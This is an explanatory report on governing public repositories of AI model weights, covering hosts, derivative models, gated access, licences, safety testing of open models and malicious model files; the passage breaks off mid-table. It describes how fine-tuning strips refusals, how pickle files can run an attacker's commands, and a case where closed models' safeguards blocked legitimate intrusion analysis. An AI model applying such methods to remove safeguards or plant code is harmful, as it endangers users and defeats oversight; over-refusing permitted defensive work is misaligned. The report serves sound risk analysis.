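# Governance of public repositories of trained model weights

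## What a public repository of model weights is

AI developers publish trained models on websites, much as programmers publish code. Someone who wants a model that writes text, transcribes speech or draws pictures can search such a site, download one, usually for free, and run it on their own computer. The largest of these sites, Hugging Face, held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. The download is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, and much of the difficulty in governing these sites comes from the nature of that file.

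A model is a long calculation. A language model, for example, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them over many rounds, and produces a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. The architecture fixes the order of the operations. The weights are numbers that a training program adjusted little by little to improve the model's predictions. Architecture and weights together determine the outputs, apart from the random draw that picks a word from the probabilities, so anyone who has both has the whole model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer has not published the training data or the code.

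The files are large. A model with 70 billion weights usually uses 2 bytes for each, or 140 gigabytes (GB) in total. Quantisation makes the files smaller by rounding every weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each weight can take only 16 values, and the same model comes to 35 GB. The actual size is a little larger because the file also stores data for recovering the approximate original weights. One common scheme keeps a 16-bit scale factor for each block of 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 39 GB.

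Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that they take fewer bits, which makes the model faster to download and lets it run on smaller machines. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 140 GB model takes about three hours to download, and a 35 GB quantised copy takes about 47 minutes. Quantising has a larger effect on who can use the model, because the 140 GB version needs several data-centre chips, while the 35 GB copy fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. Rounding also changes nearly every byte in the file, so a quantised copy behaves much like the original but doesn't match it in a byte-for-byte comparison.

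### What a repository holds

A repository consists of one model's page, files and version history, kept on a site run by a company or organisation called the host. On Hugging Face, it is a folder managed with Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. The weight files take up nearly all the space. A small configuration file describes the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. The weights are unusable without this information. Some repositories also contain the code needed to run a model with an unusual architecture.

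The model card is the page visitors read about a model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, the datasets and the evaluation results. Labelled fields at the top give the licence and any model the publisher started from. The publisher supplies all this information and may leave it out, since model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

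Each upload adds a commit, a record of what changed and when, and users can go back to earlier versions. Git displays the altered lines in a text file, but for a weight file the history shows little more than that one set of numbers has replaced another. Hugging Face also rents out storage "buckets", which keep no history and let the owner overwrite their contents. The company intends them for training checkpoints and logs, though a publisher can link one to a model's page.

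### Derivatives and family trees

Most publishers start from someone else's weights and make a derivative by training them further, merging them with others or compressing them. Hugging Face recognises four relations between a model and its parent, and all four can appear in one family tree. The following example starts from a model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. The first three levels come from Hugging Face's documentation, and the two entries at the bottom are invented to complete the tree.

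- Mistral 7B v0.1, the base model: about 7 billion weights, 14 GB
  - Layla v4, a fine-tune by the user l3utterfly: the same architecture after further training, 14 GB
    - a merge of Layla v4 with another user's model, InfinityRP v1: 14 GB
      - a quantised copy of the merge at 4 bits: about 4 GB
      - an adapter for the merge: perhaps 100 megabytes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. Merging requires no training and, in its simplest form, averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes.

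An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a base model does. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, the weights in one layer of a base model might form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA leaves that table unchanged and stores two smaller ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original as a correction. The two smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the layer. An adapter is therefore quick to make and easy to share, but it can't be used without its base model.

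Hugging Face draws these trees on its model pages from a field called "base_model", which publishers sometimes forget to fill in, even when they have nothing to hide. In August 2024 a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, in *Add base_model metadata*, proposed the missing link for a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that another account had published, and the account's owner accepted with thanks. A colleague, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, made the same suggestion to bartowski, a prolific publisher of quantised models, who promised to include the field from then on. The trees therefore leave out some links, and studies that rely on them have the same gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models and finds lineages that vary widely in size and shape, uses the same metadata and model cards.

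Bartowski is a redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models and publishes the copies. Hugging Face encourages repackaging, and in its *Model(s) Release Checklist* it advises developers to put quantised versions in separate repositories for users with limited computing power. Outsiders often publish such versions before the developer does, and many users download from them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, the lmstudio-community account, which repackages models for a desktop program, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most popular originals, had 9.6%.

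### Downloads and hosted demos

Many model pages also link to a hosted demo, which Hugging Face calls a Space. The demo is a web page where visitors can type a request or upload a picture. The host's computers run the model and send back only the result.

A demo and a download differ in who controls the model. Hugging Face can stop a demo hosted as a Space, and the Space's author can add a filter or replace the model, with either change applying to everyone from the next request. The operator can also see what people ask for. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up their own image-editing Spaces, logged 1,081 different requests within a week and returned an error message to every one. A developer who had published the weights for download could not have counted or refused those requests. After a user downloads the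 weights, the model runs without any contact with the host, and the user can fine-tune it, quantise it or upload it elsewhere. If the weights behind a demo are also public, stopping the demo does not remove them.

### The main hosts

Six sites come up most often in discussions of open weights, and they store rather different things.

| Host | What it stores | Who may upload |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models of every kind, datasets, demos | Registered users and organisations |
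| Civitai | Models and adapters for making images and video, with sample pictures | Registered users |
| ModelScope (Alibaba) | Models of every kind, datasets, demos; most widely used in China | Registered users and organisations |
| Ollama | Models, mostly quantised, packaged for Ollama's own program | Ollama's staff for the main library; registered users under their own names |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Mainly code; ordinary files may not exceed 100 megabytes, so large weights need add-on storage or another host | Registered users and organisations |
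| Kaggle (Google) | Datasets, competition code and models | Registered users and organisations |

Popular models tend to be on several repositories. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, and Ollama offers quantised versions in its library.

Outsiders have measured the size of Hugging Face better than that of any other repository. Bouchaud and Semenzin put its holdings in July 2026 at over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. Longpre and colleagues had found 1.88 million models in August 2025, so the number grew by more than half in eleven months. Other totals are less consistent. Nvidia's September 2026 announcement gives 3 million models but only 500,000 datasets, and a single page of Hugging Face's own documentation gives both 500,000 and 1.5 million datasets.

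The raw number of models overstates how many anyone has to watch, because downloads are concentrated in a fraction of them. Longpre and colleagues excluded more than a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each, and the remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Just 2,875 models, drawn from each week's 200 most popular, accounted for 49.6%. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face, which is how they obtained the full logs. The paper acknowledges that downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because some old models owe their numbers to testing software that fetches them automatically. Even so, a host that closely examined a few thousand repositories would cover about half of all downloads.

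The developers of those models are increasingly Chinese. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that Chinese-developed models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. Longpre and colleagues, who counted downloads by publishing account and included only models less than a year old, found a Chinese share of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, already ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Unaffiliated users and international online groups together accounted for more than half. A government that wants to regulate these downloads through developers will find that many are abroad or are not companies, so regulation depends more on the host.

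### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest host of model weights, for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Delangue said that the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who left in November and was back at work on 1 December, had not derailed the plan.

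Regulators might not clear Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story from October, cites two people familiar with the matter who said US Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The questions are part of a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia and may lead to nothing.

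Huang's announcement promises neutrality: Hugging Face will remain an open platform, carry models "from every model builder", and support rival chips and clouds, and developers will not have to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks such commitments, counts four of them and notes that three also appear in the company's filing with the securities regulator, while the one about hardware comes only from Huang. None takes effect before the sale closes. Nvidia also describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, so it would own the platform as well as many of the models and datasets on it. Axios, in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), pointed out that Nvidia would learn which models are trending and which datasets its customers download. The promises cover chips, clouds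 and access, but they don't explain how Hugging Face will decide what to remove, and Huang expresses only a general hope of improving "safety" along with reliability.

### The comparison with code packages

Programmers have shared code through public registries for decades. This report compares model repositories with two of them, npm and PyPI, which host JavaScript and Python packages respectively. Like model repositories, both let strangers upload files that other people run, and they have developed routines for finding faults, announcing them and getting repairs to users. Those routines depend on two properties of code packages that weight files lack.

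A software package is mostly readable text, though some packages include compiled parts. Some authors also scramble their code on purpose, which reviewers treat as a warning sign. A reviewer can find the line that deletes a file or sends off a password, and a maintainer can correct that line without changing the rest. A file of 70 billion weights has no such line, so harmful behavior can't be found and corrected this way.

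A package also declares its dependencies, the other packages it needs, by name and version. The installer fetches them from this list, so the program would fail if its author left one out. A derivative model runs whether or not its card names a parent, because a fine-tune, a merge or a quantised copy already contains the parent's weights in altered form. Projects that depend on a package can pick up a repaired version at their next installation, but existing derivatives of a repaired base model stay as they were until somebody makes them again from the new weights. Only adapters resemble packages here, since they need a base model at run time, and even an adapter may not work properly with weights other than those it was trained for.

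The training data would also be worth declaring, since it shaped the weights. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Takedown, revocation and recall

"Pulling" a model can mean three different things. In a takedown, the host stops serving the model from its site. In a revocation, the developer withdraws access to the model or permission to use it. A recall takes already distributed copies out of use.

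If someone discovered a serious fault in Layla v4, the fine-tune in the family tree above, Hugging Face could take down its repository within minutes. The merge would remain in a different repository under a different account, along with everything made from it. The developer could withdraw permission to use Layla v4, if the licence allows this, and law-abiding companies might comply, but their copies would still run. A recall would require finding out who holds copies and persuading each holder to delete them. A car maker can attempt a recall because owners register their cars, but a host that allows downloads without a login has no such register. Even gated access, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading, records only the first recipient of each copy.

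When a model runs only as a hosted demo, the three acts have nearly the same effect, because once the operator switches it off, no copies are left to recall.

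## What developers decide before they publish weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't get the copies back, so the most important decisions come before the upload. The developer chooses how much of the model to release, to whom and on what terms, and which tests to run first. The author of a code package makes the same choices but can fix a mistake later.

### From closed service to full download

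Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. Her examples reflect how developers first released each system, and some have since moved to a different level. The table's last column adds whether the developer can still withdraw what it released.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
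|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or restricted versions first, more later | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only the stages still to come |
| Hosted | A page or chat window that takes requests | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which other programs send requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
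| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research project | No |

Hosted, API and downloadable systems each come in a public and a gated form. In the gated form the developer admits only some applicants.

Solaiman calls this range a gradient because outsiders can examine more at each successive level while the developer controls less. The ability to recall a model, however, drops sharply between API access and downloadable weights, because the developer gives up nearly all its control at that step.

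*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews possible compromises between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The machines must exchange data for every new word, which makes the model slow, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden layers. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for them. Existing tools for this handle models with tens of millions of weights, while current language models have billions. For now, a developer who wants outsiders to run a large model on their own machines has to give them the whole model.

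### GPT-2, LLaMA and GLM-5.3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

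OpenAI at first shared the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2 with only a few research partners. The restriction lasted nine months, but it couldn't stop anyone from training a similar model, and in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the largest version. By the end of the nine months, OpenAI had reported minimal evidence of misuse. That could be because the delay worked or because the model was never very dangerous.

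In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, using BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating, and within days hobbyists were running quantised versions on laptops. In July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its terms.

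Gated access of this kind becomes less secure with each person admitted. If 1,000 researchers receive the files and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Solaiman recounts a similar case from 2022, in which Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

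Staged release returned in 2026 in a much shorter form. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is enough for a round of tests, but Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

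### How gated access works

On Hugging Face, a gated download goes as follows.

1. The publisher turns on access requests for a repository, writes the terms and chooses automatic or manual approval. It can add questions, for example about the applicant's employer, country or intended use.
2. The applicant logs in, answers the questions, accepts the terms and agrees to share a username and email address with the publisher.
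3. With automatic approval, the files become available at once. With manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each applicant. Hugging Face takes no part in the decision.
4. The applicant downloads the files while logged in, or with an access token, a kind of password that identifies the account to the server.
5. The publisher keeps a list of applicants and can later withdraw anyone's access. This blocks only further downloads from the repository.

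The list records what applicants said about themselves. An applicant can invent an employer, and few publishers of popular models have the staff to check.

Nothing in the files stops a recipient from passing them on. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for controlling downloads, because researchers share within their circles and a publisher can't see when someone lends out a login or sends the weights to a colleague. She still considers it a useful barrier because it makes casual sharing harder. A publisher could try to trace leaks by hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy, but Casper and colleagues report that quantising, fine-tuning or merging a model can make current marks undetectable.

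Redistributors can also lawfully publish copies of a gated model without a gate. Meta gates Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face, for instance, but its licence allows recipients to republish the model, so a redistributor who uploads a quantised copy decides whether to gate it.

### What the licences forbid

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can control what they do with it only through the licence. The two most permissive licences were written for ordinary software. The MIT licence allows any use and any change, and requires only that people who pass the model on keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark changed files, and anyone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent rights the licence granted. Neither licence forbids any use on ethical grounds, so someone who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model to write fraudulent emails may be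 breaking the law without breaching the licence.

The OpenRAIL licences, which date from 2022, add a list of forbidden uses. In the version for Stable Diffusion, these include exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others and giving medical advice. Anyone who publishes a derivative must bind its users to the same list, so the restrictions formally apply to later derivatives too. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no technical means of doing so once the model is running on someone else's computer.

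Companies also write their own licences, often with commercial terms. Meta's Llama licences list forbidden uses and require a separate agreement with Meta for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. This threshold affects few companies other than Meta's largest competitors.

Normally, only the party that granted the licence can enforce it, so a person harmed by a forbidden use can't sue for breach of contract. The developer would have to discover a breach that may have happened on a private machine, identify the user, and persuade a court that its rights cover the weights. Copyright protects human authorship, and whether numbers computed by a training program qualify remains unsettled. No court appears to have ruled against a user for breaking a use restriction on open weights. The best-known attempts at enforcement, Meta's notices over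 LLaMA, targeted the distribution of files rather than their use. The restrictions probably have the most influence on companies with lawyers, which are the users least likely to make fraudulent emails.

A developer that wants payment or control can also stop publishing the weights of its best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, has started to do this. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model without downloadable weights. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba released three more closed models within three days. It also published weights for versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video generator Wan, but has offered Wan only through an API since version 2.5. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Jordamøn attributes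 the change to the company's targets for cloud revenue and does not cite safety as a reason.

The change may not have lasted. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) reports that Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters in August 2026, under a licence that requires some kinds of business to negotiate terms once their revenue passes $50 million. The article appears to be machine-written, so the claim needs confirmation from Alibaba.

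### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Users can change an open-weight model after they download it, so the usual safety test, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, does not show what the model could become. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after trying to find out what an attacker could turn them into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

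In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they further trained a near-final version of the model with OpenAI's own methods. This removed almost all of its refusals without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields.

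For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

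OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High in both fields. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals and also included three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
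| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
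| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

Most of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing requests and being able to use a browser. Neither change helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of them. Other methods of eliciting hacking ability added at most four percentage points. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but hardly for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

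OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company released it. The test was far more demanding than a count of refusals, but it has gaps, and Wallace and colleagues name most of them. They didn't fine-tune the other open models, which might have scored higher after the same treatment, so gpt-oss may add even less than the table suggests. But their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI also tested its own product, though it ran some tests with SecureBio and took comments from outside groups.

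The test was also limited to what the best methods of mid-2025 could get out of the model. The weights will still be in circulation when better methods exist, and OpenAI won't be able to withdraw them.

### What other developers publish about their tests

Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released language models in 2025, chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. Only OpenAI reported testing its model by tampering with it. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, in anything from a sentence to a full section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies. Developers may do more than they document, as Casper and colleagues point out, but outsiders cannot judge unpublished tests.

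Reporting varied in 2026, as two releases from Z.ai, one of the ten, show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company had published no results of its own on hacking ability, on resistance to attacks that take over an AI agent, or on safeguards. Z.ai did publish hacking scores for GLM-5.3 two months later, but they measure only the model as released, so they cover only part of the question that OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

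Outside testers partly fill the gap, but their results depend on how they word their requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop working attacks step by step when no malicious purpose was stated. CAISI tested only the model as published, with its refusals in place, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

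Hosts ask very little of developers before they publish weights. Hugging Face's release checklist offers advice on presenting a model well, such as using suitable file formats and writing a full model card, and publishers are free to ignore it. Public code registries don't require a safety test before an upload either, but their users can read the code.

### Safeguards inside the weights

If tests turn up a danger, the developer can try to build protection into the model, usually by training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge largely in place, and people with the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further. Filters that check requests and answers offer no better protection, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

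Researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge after training, which they call unlearning. It has not held up well so far. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning when other teams test them, although their inventors often report thousands.

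Leaving the knowledge out from the beginning works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Before training, they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages:

- A program looked for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks.
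- A small language model read the rest and estimated whether each document was really about the unwanted subject.

In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they added the second stage for the last phase of training, which lowered the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering with both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

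The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best protection added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection added after training but didn't restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

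In absolute terms the barrier is still low. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and each attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which might cost about $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get than the computing power. The research dataset they used as a stand-in, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. They leave open how much of it an attacker would need.

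A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, such as a scientific paper or web search results. One of the added protections helped here, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence tested. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how a filtered model as large as those developers released in 2026 would behave.

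OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving a dataset leaves many of the same facts in it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that looked relevant. This may explain the different outcomes, although the models and tests also differed. If a developer reports only that it "filtered" its data, readers therefore learn very little about the protection.

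### Irreversible release and marginal risk

Since no safeguard in the weights is reliable, the decision to publish depends on a judgement about risk, and researchers disagree on how to make it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that for some highly capable models the danger could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open-source those, at least at first. Much of the case for holding back is that publication can't be reversed. When an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw in the same way. Waiting therefore has value even when the danger is uncertain, because a developer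 can still publish later but can't take back weights it has already published.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk rather than by the harm people could do with it. Marginal risk is the harm that open weights make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. For example, keeping a model closed does not protect anyone from a dangerous procedure it explains if that procedure is in every university library. They propose a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences, gathers evidence of the added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and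 colleagues found that research at the time was too limited to determine the marginal risk for threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss supplied some of the missing evidence, and its second question was about marginal risk. The study compared test scores in detail but did not examine how well laboratories, DNA suppliers or network defenders could cope with slightly better-informed attackers.

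Developers who assess marginal risk one release at a time can also miss how small increases add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Developers can do this with a fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, if they keep to it even when competitors have already published something similar.

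Evidence from 2026 suggests that the added risk often consists of earlier and less supervised access. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months before it, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before. Much of what GLM-5.2 could do was therefore already on sale, but the companies selling it could watch for misuse and close accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who get ten attempts still bypass the safeguards of leading models about half the time, so an open model should be compared with a closed model whose safeguards are imperfect.

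Z.ai reported that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM-5.3 scored below both on a test of developing attacks. If Z.ai's own figures are right, the argument that others already offer the same capabilities no longer fully justifies the release, because GLM-5.3 was better than two leading closed models at finding known flaws.

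Z.ai answered that defenders need such models too, and a case at Hugging Face supports this. While investigating an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Nvidia later formed an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and security tools. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

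Attackers have also gained. The week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents. The clearest harm so far comes from modified open-weight image generators, which Bengio and colleagues report have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This marginal risk has already materialized, and it comes from models that would not have counted as highly capable in the sense that worried Seger and colleagues.

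Registered access could give defenders some of the same benefit without a public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer their most capable hacking models to organisations that register. Hugging Face's case shows that the vendor would have to approve defenders before an emergency, lift the safeguards that block their work, and persuade them to send evidence of a break-in to an outside company. OpenAI's models turned out to be behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI might also have been the company receiving the evidence.

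## Malicious files, false names and signatures

Some model files contain code that runs when a program opens them, so a downloaded model can do harm before it generates any output. Harmful code of this kind is ordinary malware, like that found for decades in documents and programs, and hosts can scan for it automatically. These scans cannot find a backdoor in the weights themselves, because such a backdoor contains no code.

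### How opening a model can run code

Most people who build models work in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses pickle for its own files, which usually end in .pt, .pth or .bin. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that loads the file carries them out in order.

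1. The file names a Python function that rebuilds tables, and the loader fetches that function.
2. The file supplies the function's inputs, such as the size of the table and the place where its numbers begin.
3. The loader calls the function with those inputs and keeps the result.

The loader doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can publish a file that names a function for running operating-system commands, together with a command to run. The command then runs with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. The model may still load and work normally, in which case the victim notices nothing. Security researchers have warned about untrusted pickle files since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Developers kept using the format because it can save almost any Python object without extra work.

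### The safetensors format

In September 2022 Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors, which stores numbers and a description of them. A file with a single table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, at 2 bytes each, would look like this:

- 8 bytes that give the length of the header, here 80
- 80 bytes of header, in the text format JSON: `{"layer.weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}`
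- 33,554,432 bytes of raw numbers

The header gives the table's name, the type of number, the dimensions, and where the table starts and ends. A program that opens the file reads the length, then the header, and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for the name of a function, so the file contains nothing to execute. A header could still falsely list a table as extending past the end of the file, and a carelessly written loader might then read memory it shouldn't, but the official loader checks for this. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

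Other formats fall between pickle and safetensors. The table draws on remarks by Kellas and colleagues and on a classification in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of malware on Hugging Face.

| Format | What it stores | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its variants | Any Python object | Yes |
| HDF5, as the Keras library uses it | Architecture and weights | Yes, if the model has a "Lambda" layer, which holds custom Python code |
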